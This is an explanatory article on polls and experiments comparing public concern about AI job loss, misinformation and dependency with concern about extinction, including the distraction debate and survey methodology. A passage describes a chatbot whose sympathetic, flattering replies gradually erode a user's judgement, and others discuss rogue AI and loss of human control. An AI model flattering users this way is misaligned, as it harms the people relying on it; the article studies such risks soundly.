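# Public concern about AI job loss and misinformation compared with concern about human extinction

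## The two claims at issue and how concern about AI is measured

Public opinion research on artificial intelligence (AI) includes both gradual harms and the risk of human extinction. Gradual harms, also called creeping harms, build up through many small steps, as when automation removes jobs a few at a time, false information spreads, or people come to rely on AI for decisions they once made themselves. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills all of humanity. Existential risk is a broader term that also includes a permanent loss of human control. In surveys that list many such harms together, job loss and misinformation usually rank near the top and extinction near the bottom, although concern about extinction rose in several 2026 polls.

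How the public ranks these concerns bears on two claims about its attention. One is that gradual harms go unnoticed because no single event draws attention to them. The other is that warnings about extinction draw concern away from the harm AI is already doing. Surveys and experiments can partly test both claims, but how well they do so depends a good deal on how the questions are asked.

### Why gradual harm might escape notice

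The first claim is older than the debate about AI. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006) asked in a newspaper essay, *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, why Americans feared terrorism more than global warming. He answered that the human brain responds to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, imminent and sudden. On speed, he wrote that people "accept gradual changes that we would reject if they happened abruptly". For example, Los Angeles drivers had tolerated decades of increasing traffic, but Gilbert thought they would have revolted if it had all come on one summer day.

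Some experimental evidence supports this. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* describes experiments with 799 people. Those who saw climate records in yes-or-no form, such as whether a lake froze each winter, judged the impact of climate change to be 0.40 standard deviations greater (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54) than those who saw continuous data did. So a change does seem to make less of an impression when it appears as a smooth trend, at least on a chart. It is less clear whether this carries over to AI. Employers decide on layoffs and people circulate false stories, so on Gilbert's account job loss and misinformation ought to alarm people more than melting ice does.

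Crisis researchers call the wider pattern a "creeping crisis", which *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time, gives early signs, gets varying amounts of attention and meets an inadequate response from authorities. One of the paper's examples is AIDS, which had been killing Americans for years before the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985 and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown crisis. The paper names the absence of attention as a key characteristic, but it also allows that citizens may worry about a threat while politicians ignore it, so a threat the public has noticed can still be a creeping crisis.

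*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) contains the clearest explanation of why gradual harm from AI is hard to see. Li and colleagues use the example, which they do not claim is common, of a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, yet over many sessions the person may find other explanations harder to consider. They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. First, it has no striking moment and leaves no single bad answer to copy and inspect. Second, its cause is uncertain, because a lonely user may have turned to the chatbot out of loneliness. Third, measuring it requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a length of time, whereas a test of single answers needs only a scoring rule.

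If the public overlooked gradual harms in general, surveys should find little concern about job loss and misinformation. They find a lot, which is strong evidence against the broad claim. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Li and colleagues make, for two reasons. First, a pollster who reads out "job loss" has already drawn the respondent's attention to it, so a high rating shows concern (how worried people say they are about a named harm) but not salience (how readily the issue comes to mind, and how high people place it among the problems that matter to them). Second, job loss is a gradual harm with a familiar name. Slow damage to a person's judgement from a chatbot's flattery is much less familiar, and few people would think to report it.

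The neglect of gradual harms may also lie with the people who build and test AI systems rather than with the public. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences for work on deskilling (the loss of abilities people stop practising), addiction and related threats to mental health. For 2025 they found 10 such papers among about 18,000, and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss some work, though hardly enough to change this result. Yet they describe these same threats as a major topic of public conversation.

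### The distraction hypothesis

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, the journal *Nature* published an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and compared it to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

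The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, two well-known critics of the industry, made the argument at greater length that summer. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion piece for *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender (2023) listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care, and wrote that these are the real threat. They argued that corporate laboratories put out poor research that "misdirect[s] regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies are in effect telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited labour (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

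The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial twice. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) complained that the critics seem to assume "we can't be worried about two things at the same time". They added that the two sorts of risk are connected, because if addictive algorithms worsen a mental health crisis, society will cope less well with every other threat. A later version, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), put more weight on a rule of risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. Under this rule, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to set extinction risk aside. Price considered the objection that the rule would forbid almost anything if the story were frightening enough, and replied that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

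This is a good answer to the editorial's dismissal of extinction risk, but a less complete answer to the charge of distraction, which is about where people's attention actually goes rather than where it should go. Price grants that time and money are finite and that choices have to be made, and he thinks this favours handling the risks jointly. But somebody can still lose out when budgets are finite, and finding out who does requires evidence.

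It helps to split the hypothesis into three, because the evidence for each is of a different sort.

The individual version predicts that someone who reads that AI may end humanity will afterwards report less concern about bias or job loss. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this version, which they call the "distraction hypothesis", in three experiments and found no consistent sign of it. They use "immediate" for harms that AI already causes or could soon cause. This category only partly overlaps with gradual harm, since a wrongful arrest is immediate but not gradual.

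The agenda version concerns what a society talks about, and front pages and news bulletins have limited room. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* summarises a paper in which academic ethicists argue for this version. They complain that technology leaders are "monopolizing global discourse" and that reporters who invite these leaders' forecasts do the public a disservice. This version could be true even if no reader became less worried about anything.

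The third version concerns research grants, legislators' time and the content of rules. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that talk of catastrophe can support licensing requirements, costly compliance procedures and rules that apply above a set amount of computing power, all of which large laboratories can bear more easily than small developers can. The paper warns that the resulting regulation will protect the biggest firms, whereas the *Nature* editorial predicts that doom talk will weaken regulation. Both call the effect distraction, but a heavy licensing law would be evidence for the paper's claim and against the editorial's.

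A negative result on the individual version of the distraction hypothesis does not settle the other versions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI systems as human-like, says the Hoes and Gilardi experiments weigh against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A single survey cannot test any of the versions either, because it measures concern at one moment and the hypothesis is about a change. Job loss may top a list of concerns and still worry fewer people than it would have without extinction warnings.

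### Where the two kinds of harm meet

Surveys list job loss and extinction separately, and much of the argument about distraction treats them as competing concerns. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes this separation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts a decisive path, in which an abrupt large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, with an accumulative path, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

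Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot because they no longer believe anything official, and governments absorbed in crises at home cannot coordinate a response. None of these problems would have been existential alone. She argues that the harms near the top of the survey lists could be the early stages of human extinction, which is near the bottom, or at least of an equally permanent collapse.

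The scenario shows that such a path is conceivable, but not how probable it is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 demonstrated. Interconnection explains how trouble would spread better than it explains why nobody would ever recover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, arguing that in accounts like this one every feedback loop makes matters worse, as if societies would slide towards disaster without reflecting on it or resisting. Survey results matter to this dispute because a public that already ranks job loss among its chief worries about AI is at least in a position to push back, though it may not do so.

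Kasirzadeh's distinction affects how poll answers should be interpreted. A respondent who selects "job loss" but not "human extinction" may still fear that mass unemployment will end in a broken society, and the "extinction" item doesn't record that fear.

### What a poll question measures

Pollsters ask about at least four things that people often conflate: how concerned respondents are about a harm, how likely they think it is, how severe they think it would be, and how much priority they think it should have over other problems. A person can regard extinction as the worst possible outcome but not worry about it because they think it is very improbable. Someone else may consider job loss nearly certain and fairly mild.

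Hoes and Gilardi's first study asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. They later suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. Respondents rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about as serious.

Even careful readers can confuse these measures. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a survey of American polls, cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University question about how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, because 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned. That is a fair inference if "a risk" means any chance above zero. The question did not measure how large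 a chance people had in mind, or whether they would put the matter ahead of the cost of living.

The format of a question matters as much as its wording:

- In a list rating, people rate or tick each harm separately, so concern about one need not lower concern about another.
- A stand-alone question asks about a single harm, with nothing beside it for comparison.
- A forced choice makes people pick one harm over another, and so creates a trade-off whether or not they felt one before.
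- Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, has people pick the most and least compelling item from a series of small sets, which gives every item a relative score.
- A national-priority question sets AI against matters such as health care or inflation; if it is open-ended, people must think of AI unprompted, which comes closest to measuring salience.
- In a controlled experiment, researchers show different material to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers afterwards.
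- Message tests use similar methods to find out which warning persuades people best.

Small changes to a survey question can greatly change the results. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center offered Americans a middle answer, and 37 percent chose it, while 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34 percent chose good and 55 percent chose harm. The questions also differ in substance, since Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac asked for a forecast. The 9 percent and the 34 percent therefore should not be read as a trend in optimism.

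### Samples and margins of error

Poll results also depend on how respondents are chosen. Roser's comparison uses only polls with probability samples, whose members are selected at random from the population. Quinnipiac called randomly generated telephone numbers, while Pew, Gallup, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned members of online panels that they or their contractors had recruited at random, mostly by post. All five weighted the answers to match the adult population. People choose to join opt-in panels, and the results can be badly wrong. In Roser's example, 20 percent of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew asked its random panel the same question.

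For a random sample, simple arithmetic gives the uncertainty that comes from questioning some people and not everyone. If a share p of n respondents gives a certain answer, the standard error of that share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and about 95 percent of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. The error is largest when opinion splits evenly. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000:

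1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 1.96 × 0.0158 ≈ 0.031

In a poll of 1,000 people, a figure near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Quadrupling the sample halves that margin. For an answer that 10 percent of people give, the margin is a little under 2 points, and for a subgroup of 250 people it can exceed 6. A change between two separate polls of 1,000 is subject to the sampling error of both, so a figure near 50 percent has to shift by about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Weighting usually widens all these margins somewhat.

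This arithmetic does not account for a leading question or a missing middle answer. It also does not correct for the bias in an opt-in poll, where more respondents would only reproduce the same bias more precisely. Opt-in samples are less of a problem for experiments. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, an online service that people join by choice, so the average level of concern in their sample may not match the country's. But they assigned participants to the headlines at random, so the difference between groups is a sound estimate of how the headlines affected those participants.

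## Surveys that rate many AI harms on one list

The largest survey to put many possible AI harms on one list came from an AI company, Anthropic (2026), the maker of the chatbot Claude. For its Anthropic Public Record series, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Of the 20 harms listed, job loss worried the most respondents (64 percent), followed by cognitive dependency, in which people rely on AI until they cannot think for themselves (56 percent), and misinformation (52 percent). None of the other 17 harms worried a majority. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last at 27 percent, a figure from the Anthropic chart in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*.

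Job loss came first among both Democrats (67 percent) and Republicans (62 percent), and in every state, from 57 percent in Mississippi to 71 percent in Iowa. The result from any one small state is weak evidence, since the margin of error in Wyoming, for example, was 9.1 points, but it is very unlikely that the same harm came first in all fifty states by chance.

More than a quarter of respondents had some worry about a rogue AI, even though it ranked last. The destruction of civilisation is not quite the same as extinction, because some people might survive it.

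### How Anthropic counted worry

Anthropic asked respondents to flag each harm that concerned them personally, and then to rate how worried they were on a five-point scale. It counted everyone who chose 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher, so the 64 percent for job loss includes both people who are slightly uneasy about it and people who are very frightened.

Anthropic's figures are lower than those on most other lists, even though its low threshold should raise them. The flagging step probably explains much of the difference. In YouGov's own surveys, people give an answer for every harm they see. Anthropic's respondents could pass over a harm without much thought, and some who did might have answered "somewhat" if asked about it directly. The order of the list may also matter, because people often tick more of the items near the top. Anthropic's methodology appendix gives no information on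 whether the order varied between respondents.

Anthropic paid for the survey, wrote the list and chose the threshold, and its announcement of the results promotes its policy proposals. It is unclear which way this would bias the ranking. Anthropic has warned about catastrophic risks from AI, so it has no obvious interest in the public ranking rogue AI last. It also sells AI to employers, so public fear of job losses is not good publicity for it.

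The large sample brings the national margin of error down to 0.6 points. However, YouGov drew it from its opt-in panel, and the sample's size does not remove the panel's bias. The survey also left out people who are not online. In Anthropic's results, 70 percent of people who never use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54 percent of those who use it daily at work. Offline people presumably use AI very little, so including them might have slightly raised the share worried about job loss.

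### Where other lists place extinction

Other surveys also find less concern about extinction than about most other harms, though they did not all ask about it in the same way. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March 2026. Of these, 84 percent were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, and 41 percent about the end of the human race.

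Those two figures come from different questions. YouGov showed each person a random 15 of 25 areas that technology might affect, including misinformation. It then asked separately about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. Both questions were about technology in general, not AI. The results are only loosely comparable, but even dating, the area of least concern, worried slightly more people (44 percent) than the end of humanity did. Among Democrats, 46 percent were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of Republicans.

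A month later, YouGov's *AI* (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens about AI itself, between 31 March and 2 April 2026. Each person rated their concern about a random 10 of 15 possible results of AI. Deepfakes (forged video and audio) and the erosion of privacy came top, with 81 percent very or somewhat concerned about each. The replacement of human jobs concerned 76 percent. Extinction was again a separate question, and 45 percent were concerned about it. That question came last among those published, right after one on whether people would trust AI or military leaders more with deadly force, and this placement may have raised the figure a little.

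The gap was much narrower in a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes a survey of a probability sample of 4,446 adults from 13 to 18 August 2025. In the poll, 71 percent were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports that 77 percent were worried about political chaos caused by rivals of the United States, 67 percent about uncontrollable consequences, 66 percent about the replacement of in-person relationships and 61 percent about electricity use. The lowest of the six figures was 58 percent, for the fear that AI "could risk the future of humankind". That is 13 points below job loss, whereas rogue AI was 37 points below job loss in Anthropic's survey.

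The wording probably explains a good part of this. A respondent who finds it far-fetched that a rogue AI would destroy civilisation may still think that AI could endanger humanity in some other way. The Ipsos phrase covers all of these dangers, including some short of extinction. Anthropic's respondents could also pass over the item. These differences make it unsafe to treat the 27 percent and the 58 percent as measures of the same opinion, or to compare either directly with the 73 percent who were concerned in Quinnipiac's September 2026 question about human survival.

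*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports a smaller study with a more careful design. In October 2025, 403 people in the United States, recruited through the online service Positly, rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). They saw the concerns one at a time and in random order. Misinformation had the highest average, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job loss. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, was 13th. The suffering of AI systems was last and was the only concern with an average below 2 ("somewhat concerned").

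About half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern. The sentence on superintelligence mentions possible harm to humanity but not extinction. The other half also read a longer description of each concern, and the one for superintelligence closes with the possible end of all life on earth. Average concern across the 16 items was only 0.14 points higher in this second group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect.

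The 16 concerns also included the "ceding of more and more control to AIs", which ranked seventh, six places above superintelligence. Both could end human control, but in the first, people hand over decisions gradually, much as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative path. The ranking is only weak evidence, because the confidence intervals of many neighbouring items overlap. YouGov's spring survey found a similar but far larger gap, with 80 percent concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 45 percent about the end of the human race. Low concern about extinction therefore does not mean low concern about existential risk in the broader sense.

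### Why job loss is not always first

Job loss ranked first on Anthropic's list, fourth of 16 in the Clearer Thinking study and eighth of 15 in YouGov's AI survey. In YouGov's technology survey, the job market ranked only 16th of 25, at 62 percent. The wording also differed. "The job market" is neutral, and technology in general has created many jobs as well as destroying them, whereas "the replacement of human jobs" by AI already describes a loss.

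A harm's rank also depends partly on how finely the pollster divides up the other harms on the list. YouGov's AI list had separate entries for deepfakes, propaganda and the manipulation of human behaviour, which another pollster might have combined as misinformation. Three separate entries can push job loss down three places, while a combined entry could push it down only one.

"Misinformation" can mean different things. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (May 2026) reports a survey of 1,519 adults conducted between 3 and 8 September 2025. The survey asked about misinformation "in AI output", which most naturally means false statements by a chatbot. Clearer Thinking defined misinformation as the creation and rapid spread of false content that undermines public trust. Someone who has noticed a chatbot make a mistake might worry about false statements by chatbots but give little thought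 to the spread of false content.

Verasight found that 86 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82 percent about job loss, 81 percent about bias and 67 percent about people forming relationships with AI. The answer scale helps explain why these figures are so high. The only option between "not at all concerned" and "very concerned" was "somewhat concerned", whereas YouGov's surveys also offer "not very concerned". Verasight's respondents who were only slightly worried therefore had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all".

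A list of only harms may encourage people to express concern. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids this problem because its question allowed positive answers. The centre asked a probability-based panel what impact AI would have on various areas of life over the next ten years. Between 16 June and 19 July 2026, 69 percent of 1,320 adults expected a negative impact on privacy, 61 percent on children's safety online, 58 percent on jobs and 51 percent on the accuracy of online news and information. Only 12 percent expected a positive impact on jobs. Pessimism about jobs and misinformation evidently does not come only from lists of harms. The centre asked about 13 areas in its two 2026 surveys, but extinction was not one of them.

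The table compares the six surveys of concern. Its figures are percentages of people with at least some concern, except Clearer Thinking's, which are ranks.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Job loss | Misinformation or nearest item | Extinction or nearest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Aug 2025 | 4,446, probability | 71 | 77 (political chaos) | 58 (future of humankind) |
| Verasight | Sept 2025 | 1,519, mixed recruitment | 82 | 86 (in AI output) | no figure |
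| Travis M. | Oct 2025 | 403, opt-in | 4th of 16 | 1st of 16 | 13th of 16 (superintelligence) |
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025 | 51,993, opt-in | 64 | 52 | 27 (rogue AI) |
| YouGov, on technology | Feb–Mar 2026 | 2,177, opt-in | 62 (job market) | 84 | 41 (separate question) |
| YouGov, on AI | Mar–Apr 2026 | 1,099, opt-in | 76 | 81 (deepfakes) | 45 (separate question) |

In every survey with an item on extinction or something close to it, that item ranked below both job loss and misinformation. This is the most consistent result from the lists, and it holds across opt-in and probability samples and several wordings. The size of the gap is much less certain.

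### Evidence from outside the United States

Closely comparable lists from other countries are harder to find. In the United Kingdom, researchers at King's College London surveyed more than 4,500 university students, young adults, employers and members of the public. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI, and most expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. These results are close to the American figures, but they do not show how concern about job loss compares with concern about other harms.

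Open interviews let people name their own concerns instead of choosing from a pollster's list. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to question UK residents about AI, 32 percent brought up misuse and online harms such as fraud, deepfakes and abusive content, and 26 percent brought up ethics, fairness and social impact. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a similar but much larger project from December 2025, in which Anthropic interviewed Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Job loss and cognitive dependency were among their top fears. However, people who already use Claude and agree to talk to it about AI are hardly typical of their countries.

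### Concern about jobs over time

Americans increasingly expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that 71 percent of those surveyed by the Pew Research Center in June 2026 expected fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in August 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 percent. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows the same question and answer options for both years. The later survey included 3,488 people and had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the overall rise of 7 points is too large to put down to chance.

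Other polls also found rising concern about jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of people expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, and that concern was higher than the year before.

These are all forecasts about the country, while workers' concern about their own jobs has barely changed. YouGov has asked employed Americans how concerned they are that they will lose their job or have their hours cut because of AI. It found 35 percent concerned in July 2023 and March 2024, 34 percent in August 2024, and 35 percent in June 2025. In the spring 2026 survey, 36 percent were concerned, but that question also mentioned a cut in salary.

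Workers' expectations for their own industry have been less steady. The share who thought AI would reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025, then rose to 41 percent in spring 2026. YouGov's latest poll included only about 500 employed respondents, so some of the movement may be noise, but sampling error alone can't explain a 17-point fall.

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) explains that most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time and that comparable long-run data are rare. One exception is another YouGov series, which runs from January 2021 to January 2026 and asks working adults how worried they are that automation could take over their work within their lifetime.

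Worry about job loss appears to grow with the number of people a question covers. About a third of workers fear for their own job. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults in early June 2026, 53 percent worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). In a YouGov poll that spring, about three-quarters were concerned about AI replacing human jobs in general. The polls differ in other ways, so the exact gaps between these figures mean little, but the Clearer Thinking study found the same pattern within one sample, where 43 percent were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives and 2.4 percent said the opposite.

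Much of the concern about job loss is therefore for other people and does not seem to come from personal experience. In YouGov's spring survey, 74 percent said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI. If people noticed gradual harms only after being affected, far fewer would be worried.

Concern about job loss has also grown faster than general unease about AI. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and was still 52 percent in 2026. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share worried about the increased use of AI rose from 68 percent in 2023 to 73 percent in June 2026.

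### Which of these harms are gradual

High concern about job loss and misinformation counts against the idea that gradual harms go unnoticed, but only to the extent that people think of these harms as gradual. Job loss can build up across an economy over many years, but each layoff happens at a particular time. In May 2026, for example, the software firm Intuit told its staff that it would cut 17 percent of its workforce, and Reuters mentioned this and similar cuts as background to its poll. Misinformation can also be sudden or gradual. A single deepfake can make the news, unlike a slow loss of trust in what people see and hear. Scams, other crimes and attacks with autonomous weapons mostly happen as separate incidents, however common they become.

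Cognitive dependency is a much clearer example of a gradual harm than job loss, because no single use of a chatbot makes a person unable to think. Its second place in the Anthropic survey is therefore better evidence against the claim than job loss's first place. YouGov's AI list had four items of this sort: a decline of human oversight (which concerned 80 percent), less face-to-face contact (78 percent), a loss of creativity and drive (78 percent), and growing dependence on technology (77 percent). Fewer people were concerned about the creation of harmful weapons (72 percent) or crime (69 percent). Deepfakes are an exception, since they came top and each one is a separate incident. Even so, when a survey names a gradual harm, people are at least as ready to express concern about it as about a sudden one.

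Rainie and Anderson (2026) found similar concern in *Human Purpose in Peril*, using other kinds of question. In Elon University's national poll of 14 to 18 May 2026, 69 percent of respondents expected AI to weaken bonds between people. When asked to choose between two opposing statements, 64 percent agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose, and 36 percent agreed that it would help people find more purpose. Fifty-five percent were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, and 15 percent were confident.

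It is less clear whether people notice dependency in themselves. Anthropic asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not. Anthropic concludes that, so far, people mostly anticipate dependency rather than experience it.

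The same figures could also mean that the people who rely on AI most are the least worried about relying on it. Among people who use AI daily at work, 46 percent were worried about dependency, compared with 62 percent of those who never use it at work. This would fit a narrower version of the claim, in which people expect a gradual harm to society but miss it in their own lives. But expecting disruption from losing AI is a poor measure of damage to one's thinking. An accountant who lost spreadsheets would be badly disrupted but still able to think perfectly well. People who like AI probably also use it more and worry about it less, whatever it does to them.

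The Elon poll gives some evidence that users notice when they become dependent on AI. Among users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, 39 percent thought they were growing too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51 percent felt lazy, or felt they were taking easy shortcuts, at least some of the time. A survey cannot show whether these people are right about themselves, or whether many of the others have become dependent without realising it.

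### Breadth, intensity and missing harms

Lists are a good way to measure how many people have some concern about each harm. In all these surveys, concern is broad, and people who worry about one harm tend to worry about others. In the Clearer Thinking study, all 16 concerns were positively correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.48 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). A single factor, people's general level of concern, accounted for about half of the variation in their answers.

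This result fits poorly with the simple idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to share out, since people more worried about superintelligence would then tend to worry less about job loss. But it is weak evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because it comes from a single survey and because some people give high ratings to everything, which by itself produces positive correlations.

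Surveys that let people rate every harm freely also don't show what trade-offs they would make. Anthropic let respondents choose up to three main hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48 percent included curing diseases. But respondents could select as many of the 20 harms as they liked, and Anthropic warns against comparing the two sets of numbers.

Combining strong and weak concern can also change the order. In YouGov's AI survey, 74 percent were very or somewhat concerned about political propaganda, which tied for tenth of 15 items. When only the very concerned are counted, propaganda ranks third, at 56 percent, and job replacement drops from eighth to 11th, at 45 percent. In Verasight's survey, concern about misinformation falls from 86 percent to 58 percent when the "somewhat concerned" are left out. Extinction ranks low either way. Only 18 percent in YouGov's survey were very concerned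 about it, about half the 37 percent for the lowest item on the list, the reinforcement of societal biases.

Finally, people cannot express concern about a harm that the pollster left out. Cognitive dependency, second in Anthropic's survey, was not among Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns. Travis M. also names several worries that became more prominent during the study but were not on its list, including a financial bubble in AI companies and the effects of data centres on the environment and local communities. YouGov's 15 harms did not include data centres either. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July, while overall expectations of AI's impact on the country hardly changed.

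## Questions about extinction asked on their own, 2023 to 2026

When pollsters ask about extinction by itself, the answers vary even more than when they ask people to rate it in a list. In polls since 2023, the share of respondents who seem to take the risk seriously has ranged from 9 to 76 percent, mostly because the questions differed. Opinion has changed too, but pollsters can only measure how much by repeating the same question.

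### The 2023 baseline

The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about AI and extinction in April 2023. It recruited them through the online platform Prolific and adjusted their answers statistically to estimate the views of all US adults. By its estimate, 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

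When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and only 4 percent chose AI. Climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic also came ahead of AI. Because people could choose only one cause, the 4 percent excludes anyone who saw AI as a serious danger but nuclear war as a slightly greater one. Two years later, YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes, and nuclear war still led with 55 percent, followed by climate change (34 percent) and a pandemic (26 percent).

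Rethink Priorities estimated that in 2023, 72 percent of people worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry more strongly than expecting extinction did. Rethink Priorities suggests that people can picture job loss more easily than the end of humanity, and may feel they can do more about it. That would help explain why job loss outranks extinction on so many lists of concerns. However, a question about overall harm covers every fear a person has about AI, so it would probably predict worry better in any case.

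Some respondents may have hidden their real views because fear of extinction can sound unhinged or because dismissing it can sound naive. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely, since people may be more honest about others' opinions than about their own. The average guess was 18 percent and the median was 13 percent, compared with the 9 percent who said they thought so themselves. Even if the guesses reflect hidden beliefs, the true figure was low, and people may have overestimated how worried others were.

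### YouGov's repeated question

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. In spring 2023, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. According to the trade publication MarketingProfs, the share fell to 36 percent among 1,110 adults surveyed between 27 November and 3 December 2024. It had risen to 45 percent in the survey of 31 March to 2 April 2026.

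YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the 2026 survey. If the earlier polls had similar margins, a change of more than about 5.4 points between any two polls is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall of 10 points and the rise of 9 points both exceed that, so concern about extinction was rising before the summer of 2026, but it had only returned to its 2023 level. The 2023 figure may have been unusually high because an open letter from technology leaders calling for a pause in some AI research was in the news that spring.

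General unease about AI did not show the same rise. In March 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to select the words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 47 percent selected "concerned" and 54 percent "cautious". Both figures were the same in the spring 2026 survey. So either concern about extinction rose while general feelings stayed level, or most of the rise had already happened by March 2025.

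Greater familiarity with AI does not seem to make people dismiss the risk. In the 2024 poll, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, 13 points above the overall figure. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, compared with 41 percent overall. Self-reported knowledge is not very reliable, though, and many technology jobs have little to do with AI.

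The latest figures in the series, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, show a political divide. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45 to 44 percent). Even if each poll had included only 250 liberals, the 19-point rise would be about twice the margin of error for the change.

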